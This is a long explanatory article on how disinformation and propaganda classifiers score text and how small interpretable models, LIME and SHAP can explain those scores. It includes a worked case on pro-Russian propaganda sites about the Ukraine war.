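# Explaining disinformation classifiers with small interpretable models

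## Disinformation classifiers and what it means to explain one

A disinformation classifier is a program that takes the text of a news article or social media post and estimates how likely it is to be disinformation, meaning false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. *ExTax* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task in the usual way, as a function that maps a text to 1 (disinformation) or 0 (reliable). Other classifiers target propaganda, which is biased content that serves the interests of a state or organisation. Propaganda may contain no false statements, but researchers detect it with the same kinds of model.

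Disinformation classifiers usually return a score without reasons, which becomes a problem once someone acts on the score. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers note that automatic methods increasingly flag web content or limit its reach, and they argue that such actions should come with some form of explanation. What the explanation has to account for depends on how the classifier produces the score.

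### From an article to a score

Suppose a 700-word article about a parliamentary vote on arms deliveries is mostly routine reporting, but its second paragraph contains the sentence "The puppet regime has sold out its own people again." The classifier is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Its developers fine-tuned it, which means they took a network that had already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text and trained it further on labelled news.

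Software first splits the article into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Bašić and colleagues feed their model the title, a separator and then the body text, and they cut long articles off at 500 tokens. The end of the arms article therefore never enters the network. If the "puppet regime" sentence had been in the last paragraph, it could not have affected the score. News articles often exceed this limit. In the corpus behind *Unmasking Propaganda*, by Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), the average article has 875 tokens.

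Each token then becomes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and a stack of layers revises these vectors in the light of one another. The mechanism is attention. For every token a layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the token's query with every token's key, converts the results into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

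Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the number of entries in each key vector, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. This step adds information from "puppet" to the vector for "regime", so it differs from the vector for "regime" in "a new tax regime".

After the last layer, a small classification layer condenses the result into a single number z, and the sigmoid function squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

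s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This s is the classifier score. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives about 0.88. A threshold turns the score into a verdict. Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at 0.5 in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, for a small propaganda-detection model that ends in the same step. With a score of 0.88, the arms article counts as disinformation at a threshold of 0.5 and as reliable at a threshold of 0.9, even though the network is unchanged.

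Training sets the numbers inside the layers. For each training article with label y, the procedure computes the cross-entropy loss, −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)], which is large when the score s is far from y, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss. Creanga and colleagues first train only the new classification layer for five passes through the data, then unfreeze the last transformer layer and train both together for one more pass. The loss has no term for truth or intent, so the network learns what to look for only from the labels.

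### The models in use in 2026

Researchers now mostly use either fine-tuned encoders, such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which turn text into vectors but cannot generate text, or large language models, which they prompt for a verdict. Neither approach clearly performs better. Creanga and colleagues asked models which of 14 persuasion techniques (rhetorical devices such as loaded language or name calling) occur in an article. A fine-tuned DeBERTa reached an F1 score of 63.18, and a prompted Gemini Flash 2.5 reached 63.62. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the model flags.

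For disinformation, the ranking depends on the kind of text. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored 0.927 on social media posts, while PCoT, a prompting method that supplies a language model with knowledge about persuasion, scored 0.768. On news articles, PCoT scored higher, at 0.844 against 0.758 for RoBERTa. Developers can also fine-tune a large language model. Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026) did this in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* for the harder task of marking the exact propagandistic words in Indian news. Their fine-tuned model scored 0.412, compared with 0.364 for their best prompted model.

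*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) describes one way to get a score from a language model. A prompt asks for one word, "fake" or "real", and the method applies softmax to the raw values the model assigns to those two words. With only two options, this is the same as applying the sigmoid to the difference between the values, so the score behaves much like an encoder's.

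The alternative is to have the model write a number. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four commercial models for a verdict, a credibility score between 0 and 1 and a one-sentence rationale. Such output can be unstable. When Lai reran 249 genuine articles that DeepSeek-V3.2 had classified as fake, the verdict changed for 94 of them, even though the randomness setting was zero. Those were probably borderline cases, but people will want explanations for such cases, and an explanation of one run may not hold for the next.

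### What the labels teach

The easiest way to label an article is by its outlet. NELA-GT-2019, the dataset that Bašić and colleagues examined, holds 1.12 million articles from 260 news sources. Its makers combined ratings from seven fact-checking organisations into a grade for each source and gave every article its source's grade. An accurate story from an unreliable site is therefore still labelled "unreliable". Afroz and colleagues call this approach "highly noisy". A classifier trained on such labels can lower its loss by using anything that distinguishes the outlets, including house style and the outlet's name.

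*Exposing propaganda* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2024) shows that labelling articles by outlet can be very different from labelling them by whether they are false. In its experiment, six annotators read 95 French articles with the web addresses removed, about half of them from sites that expert agencies had identified as propaganda outlets. The annotators could fact-check the articles but did not have to. They labelled the propaganda articles "false information" at most about 30% of the time, so for most of these articles an outlet label would not reflect any falsehood that a reader had noticed.

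Labels for individual articles are a more direct measure of disinformation, since somebody has judged the text itself. They take time and expertise to produce, which keeps the datasets small, and they depend on choices that the final labels don't show. For example, the fact-checking site PolitiFact rates claims on a graded scale, so someone has to decide where on that scale "misinformation" begins. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) reports that the models' measured performance in its tests depended heavily on that cut-off.

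The most detailed labels apply to spans of text. The corpus that Creanga and colleagues used has 536 articles with 8,981 spans, each labeled with a persuasion technique, and Afroz and colleagues added 3,922 spans in 1,266 Indian articles. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) traces the spread of this kind of annotation from English news to memes, parliamentary debates and social media. A classifier can learn from span labels where the rhetoric is, but not whether a claim is false, because honest opinion writing uses loaded language too.

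A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels can still become sensitive to rhetoric. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) trained a propaganda detector on such labels, and the detector wrongly flagged 80 of 553 harmless articles written by the model Llama 3.1. The flagged articles contained 2.6 persuasion techniques on average, compared with 2.2 in the rest, a small but statistically significant difference.

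### Why text alone does not check facts

The pipeline above does not check claims against any outside source. If the arms article gives the vote as 312 to 240 and the real count was 240 to 312, the classifier has no parliamentary record to compare it with. A large network may have stored some facts in training, but these cannot include yesterday's vote. For such a claim, the classifier can use only the article's wording, topic and presentation.

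Experiments with rewriting partly support this. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) tested three mid-sized language models on news articles rewritten in a different style but with the same claims. False stories were written like CNN or New York Times articles, and true ones like tabloid stories. On one dataset, the most damaging version reduced LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy from 87% to 37%, well below chance, while its confidence stayed high. All the rewrites came from older benchmark material generated by GPT-3.5, and Singh and colleagues concede that such odd text might worsen a model's performance on any task.

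Style doesn't fully explain the false alarms, though. Lai rewrote 50 genuine entertainment articles in a hard-news style, which should have reduced false alarms if tone caused them. DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled 10% of the articles fake both before and after the rewrite, while GPT-5.2's share rose from 22% to 32%. Something about the subject matter seems to make the models more likely to call these stories fake, whatever their tone.

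Developers can give a classifier evidence from outside the text. In the PolitiFact tests in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, the small model GPT-4o-mini with retrieved news matched the larger GPT-4o without it, but only where contemporary coverage existed. The news service had nothing relevant for roughly 76% of the claims.

### The terms for judging an explanation

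A feature attribution assigns each word or passage a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. A passage here is a sentence or group of sentences that the explanation treats as one unit. For the arms article, an attribution might give "puppet regime" +0.21 and the vote count −0.04. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several ways to compute these numbers, including deleting words and measuring the change in output, and the methods behind the widely used tools LIME and SHAP.

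A surrogate is a simple model that researchers fit to the classifier's outputs to describe it. A local surrogate covers one article. It might be a weighted sum of sentences that approximates the classifier's scores for many copies of the arms article, each with different sentences missing. A global surrogate covers many articles, and might be a list of 200 weighted words that reproduces most of the classifier's verdicts on a year of political news.

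Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs. If the surrogate is a word list and it gives the same label as the classifier on 930 of 1,000 articles, its fidelity is 93%. Articles that both label incorrectly still count as matches.

Faithfulness is a stricter demand. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation that marks "puppet regime" as the reason for a high score is unfaithful if the score came from the outlet's name in the opening line. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. An editor will find "puppet regime" a sensible reason and the opening line a baffling one, whichever produced the score.

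High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature relies on this assumption. But one model could flag the arms article for its insults and another for its outlet, and if the rude articles in a dataset all came from the same few outlets, the two models would rarely disagree.

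Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, not whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical judge who mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending prediction for the model's actual reasoning, and suggest that this may be the worst case. They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful, and prefer to measure how faithful a method is rather than pass or fail it.

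The same caution applies to explanations that come from the model itself. Several studies have cast doubt on whether attention weights show which words mattered, and a language model's written rationale may be no more reliable. Afroz and colleagues object to rationales that a model writes after its verdict, because these cannot have guided it, so they make their model write its reasoning first. The reasoning could then influence the verdict, but whether it does so still needs testing.

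### What a small model might be explaining

If a small, readable model marks "puppet regime" as the most suspicious phrase in the arms article, that result could reflect a property of the large classifier, of the training data, or only of the small model.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, addressed part of this problem for feature attribution. To measure how much a feature matters, one has to estimate what the model would output without knowing that feature, which means filling in a value for it. One option ignores how features are related. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature xᵢ by a coefficient βᵢ and adds up the results, the attribution is then βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average, so a feature with a coefficient of zero gets no credit. The other option fills in values that usually accompany the known features, which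 can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Chen and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts death within five years. Body mass index received credit even though they had left it out of the model, because it correlates with features that were included.

They regard both answers as legitimate. Attributions that are true to the model suit someone who has to deal with that model, while those that are true to the data suit someone who uses the model to study the world, such as a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response.

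How well a separate small model can explain a large classifier depends largely on how it was trained. A surrogate learns from the large classifier's outputs, so it at least imitates the right model, and one can check its fidelity. An independently trained small model learns from the original labels, without using the large classifier. In their 2024 study, Faye and colleagues used an independently trained model, CATS, to pick out the sentences that contribute most to a verdict of propaganda. CATS has 0.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers), against 125 million for the RoBERTa classifier they trained on the same labels.

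On English test articles, CATS was right 95.3% of the time and RoBERTa 99.7%. If both figures are for the same articles, the two models must agree on at least 95% of them, because both are nearly always right. That would be excellent fidelity for a surrogate, but here it is almost no evidence of how RoBERTa works. A third model, which used only word frequencies, reached 98.5%, so there was evidently more than one way to get the labels right. A cue that models of different designs all use is probably a real pattern in the data, while a cue that only one of them uses may just reflect that model's design.

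### Who is asking

A fact-checker with a queue of flagged articles wants to know which passages to check first and whether the score gives any reason to doubt a particular claim. Attribution can help set that order, but it gives no reason to doubt a claim if the classifier responded to tone. Sun treats an explanation's practical value as a separate quality, utility, measured by whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

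The publisher of the arms article wants to know only what in the text led to the flag, and whether the verdict would have been different without it. Chen and colleagues discuss a similar case, a loan applicant whom a bank's algorithm has turned down. In their simulation, applicants who changed the features that affected the model's output lowered their predicted risk of default far more than applicants who followed attributions that spread credit across correlated features. A publisher appealing a flag likewise needs an explanation of the classifier that made the decision, because an account of what propaganda generally looks like would be of little use.

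An auditor asks about the system as a whole, especially whether it makes more errors on some kinds of journalism than on others. Lai found that DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of genuine entertainment stories fake but only 7.4% of genuine hard news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. No explanation of a single article would have revealed this difference. The auditor will also want to know whether a classifier still depends on the outlet's identity after its developers have deleted every outlet name from the text. Attributions that are true to the data are useful here, because they can credit a feature the model never received if its other inputs act as proxies for that feature.

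## A worked case: detecting propaganda about the war in Ukraine

The 2024 study by Faye and colleagues, which introduced the comparison between CATS and RoBERTa described above, examined propaganda about the war in Ukraine with human readers, large classifiers, small readable models and a list of vague words. We can therefore compare what each of them picked up.

### Five propaganda sites and the regular press

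The propaganda comes from five websites, all created after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and Viginum, the French state agency that monitors foreign interference online, had identified them as propaganda sources. The largest, with 12,427 articles, is RRN (Reliable Recent News, formerly Reliable Russian News), which looks like an ordinary news site and takes a pro-Russian line. Tribunal Ukraine (4,975 articles) accuses Ukraine of war crimes in a more aggressive style, while War on Fakes (344) publishes short denials of Russian war crimes. Notre Pays (480) and La Virgule (503) started a year later and publish polarising stories in French. According to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2023), French authorities came to see RRN and War on Fakes as part of the same broad operation as Doppelganger, a campaign that impersonated real media.

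These counts add up to 18,729 articles, as do the counts for the nine languages. In their 2026 follow-up, Faye and colleagues give 12,427 as the total for the whole collection, but that is the figure for RRN alone. The number of distinct stories must be well below 18,729, because several of the sites publish translations. For example, every Tribunal Ukraine article exists in five languages, so its 4,975 documents are probably 995 distinct stories.

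For comparison, Faye and colleagues collected regular press articles that were published after the invasion, mentioned Russia and Ukraine, and were 1,000 to 10,000 characters long. They report 1,004 English articles from 11 outlets, but their counts for each outlet add up to only 904. More than half of the English articles come from the Associated Press. The 1,367 French articles come almost entirely from *Marianne*, *Le Monde* and *Libération*.

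About three quarters of the articles in each language are propaganda (3,219 propaganda and 1,004 other articles in English, 4,141 and 1,367 in French). A program that always answered "propaganda" would therefore be right about 75% of the time, which is the baseline for the accuracies below.

### What six annotators saw

Before turning to classifiers, Faye and colleagues tested whether people could tell the two kinds of article apart by reading them. They drew 48 French articles from each side, and the six annotators mentioned earlier answered yes or no for each of 11 labels. One press article was dropped because it contained little except video links and a cookie notice, which left 95. The labels were similar to those in *A Multi-Label Dataset of French Fake News* (Icard, Maine and colleagues, 2024), which covered 100 articles, all from outlets considered unreliable. Adding the regular press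 let Faye and colleagues check which labels separate the two kinds of article.

Nearly all of the labels helped distinguish the propaganda from the press articles. The annotators found close to 90% of the press articles "Descriptive", meaning that they mainly report facts or events, compared with about 60% of the propaganda. They called about 70% of the propaganda "Subjective" but only 20% of the press articles, and they judged the sources adequate in 35% of the propaganda and 80% of the press articles. Only "Satirical" was too rare to be useful.

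Annotators never applied the labels "False Information" or "Fake News" to a press article. For the propaganda articles, "Fake News" was more common, at over 40% compared with at most about 30% for "False Information", so annotators sometimes called an article fake news without identifying anything false in it. Faye and colleagues had deliberately left "Fake News" undefined to see how people would use it. The label "Propaganda" appeared most often with "Fake News", "Pejorative" and "Exaggeration", which suggests that the annotators were reacting to the writing at least as much as to the claims.

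How much the annotators agreed is harder to judge. Faye and colleagues measured agreement on each article as |2x − 1|, where x is the share of annotators who answered yes. This is 0 for an even split and 1 when everybody agrees. Every label averaged above 0.4, which the researchers describe as moderate to high. But six people tossing coins would average 0.31, so a label only just above 0.4 would be fairly weak evidence.

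The task may also have been easier than it looks. The annotators included the designers of the experiment. Five articles mentioned their own outlet in the text, and another 11 broke off at a request to subscribe, which strongly suggests they came from real newspapers. Faye and colleagues repeated the analysis without those 16 articles and found the same main contrasts.

### The classifiers and their accuracy

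Faye and colleagues then trained classifiers on the larger collection, with the type of site as the label. They used 80% of the articles for training, 10% for choosing the best version of each model and 10% for the final test. RoBERTa and its French counterpart CamemBERT are the large models. The others are much simpler:

| Language | Model | What it works from | Test accuracy | Approximate errors |
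|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | RoBERTa | Full text | 0.997 | 1 in 422 |
| English | TF-IDF forest | Word frequencies | 0.985 | 6 in 422 |
| English | CATS | Word vectors and syntax | 0.953 | 20 in 422 |
| French | CamemBERT | Full text | 0.997 | 2 in 551 |
| French | TF-IDF forest | Word frequencies | 0.963 | 20 in 551 |
| French | CATS | Word vectors and syntax | 0.946 | 30 in 551 |
| French | XGBoost | Counts and scores, no words | 0.921 | 44 in 551 |

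The error counts are estimates that assume each test set held a tenth of the articles. TF-IDF gives each word a weight that rises with its frequency in the article and falls with the number of other articles that contain it. A random forest then uses these weights to classify the article by combining the votes of many decision trees. The model does not use word order, but it made only about six errors in English.

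A near-perfect score is weak evidence that RoBERTa has learned to recognise propaganda when word counts do almost as well. Faye and colleagues raise this concern and warn that the models might do worse on other topics. The random split also put articles from the same sites in both the training and the test set. In 2026 Faye and colleagues called the 99.7% suspicious and built a hybrid model on the same data, intended to work better on new sources.

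### How CATS marks sentences

*Encodeur hybride pour la détection automatique de désinformation* (Faye, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2023) describes CATS (Cognitive Attention To Syntax), which derives attention weights from grammar. In an ordinary transformer, these weights are learned in training, differ from layer to layer and are hard to interpret. For CATS, a standard parser first turns each sentence into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on. In "The puppet regime has sold out its own people again", "puppet" depends on "regime", and "regime" depends on "sold". CATS then builds a table of attention weights in which words pass information up the tree, in amounts that depend on how far apart they are.

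If X stacks the vectors of the words and A is this table, the layer computes

H = AX

where H holds the new vectors, each a mixture of a word and the words below it. Compared with the attention formula in the previous section, the queries and keys have gone and A takes the place of the softmax term. The layer has nothing to train. The learning happens in the classification layer that follows, and the word vectors at the start come from fastText, an existing tool that gives each word the same vector wherever it appears.

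The table A is also invertible, so one can undo the mixing and calculate how much each token contributed to the prediction. This is the main attraction of CATS as an explanation tool, because the contributions come from the model's own arithmetic and not from a second model fitted to approximate them. CATS was not obviously less accurate either, at least among small models. On a set of PolitiFact articles, it scored 0.916, compared with 0.889 for the same network with ordinary attention. It also learned something useful from only 50 articles, which were too few for the ordinary version to learn anything.

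A list of token contributions is tedious to read, so Faye and colleagues combined the contributions by sentence and highlighted the sentences that counted most towards "propaganda". They don't say how they combined them, which could matter because adding up the contributions would favour long sentences with many slightly suspicious words, whereas averaging would favour short insults.

Faye and colleagues wrote in 2023 that CATS identifies turns of phrase typical of disinformation, not false facts. They suggested using it to help human fact-checkers or to warn readers.

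### The article about Biden in Warsaw

The example in the 2024 study is an English article about a speech by Joe Biden in Warsaw. CATS classified the article as propaganda. It calls the speech a "rant" and a "smug stand-up", compares Biden's 20 minutes unfavourably with the hour and three quarters Vladimir Putin had spoken the day before, and ends with a jibe about American propaganda.

CATS highlighted three sentences. Faye and colleagues describe the first as exaggerated praise and the other two as pejorative. They find a racist insinuation in the third, evidently the remark that the children at the speech were "of different races too". An editor would probably accept all three as signs of propaganda.

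The choice is less convincing because CATS left out other sentences in the article that also contain propaganda cues. Faye and colleagues say that this makes the selection hard to interpret. The highlighting does not show why these three sentences outrank the one with "smug stand-up", if that is not among them. Faye and colleagues also present only this one article, which they chose as representative, and do not report how often the highlighted sentences in other articles look as sensible.

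They ran a second tool, VAGO, on the same text. VAGO underlined "Old" in "Old Joe", along with "trivial" and "simple", all of which the writer uses to belittle Biden. It missed "smug", which was not in its word list, and constructions such as "even a child" and "by the way", where the insult lies in the phrasing. It also underlined some words that have little to do with the writer's attitude, such as the preposition "about" in a mention of a rant about Western unity, and "weaker" and "stronger" in a line the article quotes from Biden.

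### Counting vague and subjective words

These errors follow from how VAGO works. It isn't trained, but uses a fixed lexicon and some rules for when context makes a word precise, as in "5 feet tall". *Measuring vagueness and subjectivity in texts* (Icard, Claveau and colleagues, 2023) sorts the lexicon into four types: approximation ("about", "almost"), generality ("some", "at most"), degree ("big", "old") and combinatorial vagueness, where a word combines several criteria ("beautiful", "intelligent"). The paper counts the last two types as subjective, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether someone is old or intelligent. Of the lexicon's 1,640 terms at the time, 1,570 were combinatorial.

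For a sentence of N words, with V standing for the number of terms of each type, the scores are

vagueness = (V_approximation + V_generality + V_degree + V_combinatorial) / N

subjectivity = (V_degree + V_combinatorial) / N

detail = P / (P + V_all)

where P is the number of named entities, such as people, places, institutions and dates. Take a sentence saying that Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid make up the largest portion of the US federal budget. It has four names and one listed word, "largest", so its detail score is 4/5. But "largest" also makes VAGO classify it as opinion, although anyone could check it against the budget. On ten sentences that the Pew Research Center had used in a survey, VAGO recognised all five opinions but only two of the five factual statements.

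For the war articles, the 2024 version of VAGO added first-person pronouns and exclamation marks as signs of opinion. Faye and colleagues compared its scores with the human labels on the 95 annotated articles. The "Subjective" label correlated most strongly with VAGO's opinion score, at 0.384, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. The score therefore accounts for about 15% of the variation in that label (0.384 squared). "Descriptive" correlated with vagueness at −0.371, so articles with more vague words tended to seem less factual to the annotators. The highest correlation for "Propaganda" was 0.249.

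Only four of the 30 correlations in the comparison were statistically significant, and all four involve "Subjective" or "Descriptive". Faye and colleagues write in their conclusion that vague markers also correlate significantly with exaggeration and poor sourcing, but neither correlation was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

The weakest result is for "Vague", the label one would expect VAGO to match best. Its correlation with the vagueness score was 0.163. Faye and colleagues suspect that the definitions differ, since the annotators judged whether an article was short on details and specific facts, while 96% of the lexicon consists of degree and combinatorial terms such as "good". This is plausible but incomplete, because the detail score, which counts names and dates and is much closer to what the annotators judged, correlated about as weakly (−0.180). If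 an explanation used VAGO to mark "vague language", the word "vague" would therefore have a different meaning from the one these annotators used.

Faye and colleagues scored the larger collection with VAGO-N, a neural copy of the lexicon. Press articles scored significantly higher than propaganda on detail, but the differences in vagueness and opinion were not significant. If this holds more generally, a lack of names and dates may be a better sign of this kind of propaganda than loaded adjectives.

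The difference was clearer in a newer campaign. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) applied VAGO to 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that impersonated news media as part of Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that uses language models to write its articles. Compared with 2,385 articles from the Ouest-France press group, the propaganda was more subjective (0.54 against 0.48) and much less objective (0.55 against 0.74) on a scale that weighs names, figures and other factual markers against subjective ones. It also had about a third as many quotations. Some of these features were deliberate, since one article still contained a ten-point checklist from the model's instructions, which included condemning Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky and not mentioning other media. But the two groups also differ in whether a human wrote the articles and in the number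 of outlets, and Icard and colleagues accept that these differences contribute to the gaps along with the propaganda itself.

### Punctuation, length and the spelling of Kyiv

The French XGBoost model builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Faye and colleagues measured each sentence's length, its three VAGO scores, its sentiment (positive or negative), and its counts of parts of speech and grammatical relations, then added these up over all the sentences of an article. The model received only these totals, not the article's words.

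They then used SHAP, a tool that divides a model's prediction among its inputs, to see which numbers mattered. Grammatical features mattered most. The amount of punctuation ranked first, followed by sentence length, clausal modifiers (clauses that modify a noun), grammatical subjects and the number of sentences.

Since the inputs are sums, this list may not be about style. The sentence lengths in an article add up to the length of the article. The number of sentences is another measure of length, and longer articles will also contain more commas and more subjects. The propaganda articles were significantly shorter than the press articles, so XGBoost may largely have been separating short articles from long ones.

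Punctuation also differed, even after Faye and colleagues divided the counts by the number of tokens. The propaganda had more full stops and fewer commas, question marks and quotation marks. The lack of quotation marks fits the annotators' view that these articles cite too few sources, but the analysis of XGBoost can't separate the effect of quotation marks from that of length. The analysis also doesn't support a claim in *Propaganda Forensics* that the 2024 study showed VAGO to rival RoBERTa. Faye and colleagues report no accuracy for VAGO alone, and XGBoost, whose inputs included the VAGO scores, made roughly 44 errors while CamemBERT made two.

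The vocabulary is easier to interpret. In the French articles, "Kiev", "Zelensky", "Biden", "armes" (weapons) and "Allemagne" (Germany) were more common in the propaganda, while "Kyiv", "Poutine", "invasion", "guerre" (war) and the names of weekdays were more common in the press. Some of these differences reflect a political line, since the propaganda mentions Ukraine's leader more and the press mentions Russia's more. But weekdays are common in any dated news report, and "lire" (read), which was also more common in the press, may come from links to other stories on the newspapers' pages. The spelling of a city's name often depends on house style. A classifier could use any of these words to label articles correctly, but a publisher whose article was flagged for using "Kiev" would have good grounds to complain.

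### Whether the marked sentences explain RoBERTa

Faye and colleagues say they trained CATS to find out which markers it learns, and it works for that purpose. Their study doesn't support treating the three sentences in the Biden article as the reasons RoBERTa would flag it. CATS was trained independently, not as a surrogate for RoBERTa, and the study doesn't measure how often the two models give the same verdict or compare which passages they rely on.

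The error counts suggest that the two models classify articles differently. In English, CATS made about 20 errors and RoBERTa about one. If both were tested on the same articles, RoBERTa correctly classified nearly every article that CATS got wrong, so it must have detected something in them that CATS missed or weighted differently. People would most want explanations for those articles, but the sentences CATS highlights in them would support the wrong classification.

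Icard and colleagues trained a neural model, VAGO-N, to imitate VAGO. They trained it on 85,000 sentences that VAGO had scored and tested it on 21,000 others, where it accounted for 86% of the variation in subjective vagueness. VAGO-N is a surrogate in the sense defined earlier, except that here the large model imitates the simple one. Because VAGO's word list is open to inspection, Icard and colleagues could also check whether VAGO-N used the same words. In the sentences on which the two models disagreed most, VAGO-N relied mainly on words from the list but gave them different weights. It also used words that were not on the list. Some of these, such as "ringard" (tacky), were good candidates for inclusion, but "sabbatique" (sabbatical) was a mistake. So even a close copy can depend on somewhat different cues from the original, and CATS is not a copy of RoBERTa.

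The highlighted sentences are better evidence about the articles than about how RoBERTa classifies them. They suggest that belittling and boastful sentences help to distinguish these five sites from the regular press, which agrees with the annotators' use of "Pejorative" and "Exaggeration". But word frequencies, punctuation and probably length also separate the two groups, and RoBERTa could have used any mixture of these. One could start to find out by deleting the three sentences from the Biden article and checking whether RoBERTa's score falls. Faye and colleagues don't report the score for either version.

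## Finding the passages behind one decision

Deleting the three sentences that CATS highlighted and rerunning RoBERTa would test one guess about what drives RoBERTa's score. Without a guess, there are too many combinations of sentences to try deleting, more than a billion for a 30-sentence article. Attribution methods try a small share of these combinations and use the resulting scores to estimate how much each passage contributed.

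### Removing text and rerunning the classifier

Most of these methods share a procedure. The software divides the article into units, usually words or sentences, and makes many copies of it, removing or replacing a different random selection of units in each. It runs the classifier on every copy, then fits a simple model that predicts the score from which units are present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the simple model as a weighted sum:

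g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

Here M is the number of units, z′ᵢ is 1 if a copy contains unit i and 0 if it doesn't, and φᵢ is the unit's attribution. The constant φ₀ is the predicted score for a copy with everything removed. The result is a local surrogate, as defined earlier. The software only needs to submit text and read the scores, so the procedure works on any classifier, including one that an outsider can reach only over the internet.

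The seemingly easier method of removing one unit at a time and noting how far the score falls can give badly wrong results. Suppose a post has three sentences. Sentence A reports a vote, B calls the government a puppet regime, and C calls its ministers traitors. The classifier gives 0.9 if B or C is present and 0.1 otherwise. Removing any one sentence leaves the score at 0.9, because at least one of B and C remains. All three sentences therefore get an attribution of zero, even though removing B and C together would lower the score to 0.1.

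Only copies that lack both B and C reveal what the classifier depends on. Three sentences allow just eight versions of the post, so one can score them all. A linear fit that counts every version equally gives

g = 0.3 + 0 × A + 0.4 × B + 0.4 × C

These weights are reasonable, but the fit is not very good. It predicts 0.3 for versions with no insult, 0.7 for one insult and 1.1 for two, so it is off by 0.2 every time, and 1.1 is not a possible score. The fit accounts for 67% of the variation in the scores (an R² of 0.67). The rest comes from the overlap between B and C, which a sum of separate weights can't express. Transformers often combine words in ways that aren't additive, so the software should report R² along with the weights.

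### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best-known version of this procedure. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an article x as the simple model that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, L measures how badly the simple model g reproduces its scores, and Ω penalises complexity. For text, they use linear models with at most K words and measure the error as

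L = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. Each copy has a proximity weight, πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is the kernel width, so copies that keep most of the text count more. LIME makes each copy by randomly choosing how many words to keep, and then which ones. After making the copies, it selects the K most useful words with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and fits their final weights by least squares.

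The proximity weights can change the result a great deal. In the three-sentence example, with the cosine distance that Ribeiro and colleagues suggest for text and a kernel width of 0.25, a version missing one sentence has a proximity weight of 0.58, and a version missing two has 0.06. Fitting all eight versions with these weights gives B and C only about 0.09 each, compared with 0.4 in the equal-weight fit. Sentence A gets a small, unwarranted positive weight (0.015). The versions without any insult barely count, so the result moves towards the zeros obtained by removing one sentence at a time.

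*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that widening the kernel hardly changed LIME's explanations of a linear model. This is expected, because in a linear model, removing a word changes the score by the same amount whatever other words are missing. The kernel width matters when passages overlap or interact, as they may in an article with several insults.

LIME has nevertheless exposed faults in classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the explanation highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same headers, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the fault.

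### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) replaces LIME's choice of weights with a rule from cooperative game theory, which deals with how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the units of text and the payoff is the change in the score. The Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of units that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of units in the set, and f(S) is the score when only those units are present. The result is the average amount the score rises when unit i is added, over all the orders in which the units can be added. In the example, B raises the score by 0.8 if it is added before C and by nothing if it is added after. Each happens in half of the orders, so B gets 0.4. C gets 0.4 for the same reason, and A gets 0.

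Lundberg and Lee showed that among weighted sums, only the Shapley values have three properties together:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and φ₀ add up to the classifier's actual score for the article.
- Missingness: a unit that is absent from the article gets no credit.
- Consistency: if the classifier changes so that a unit's contribution rises or stays the same whatever else is present, its attribution doesn't fall.

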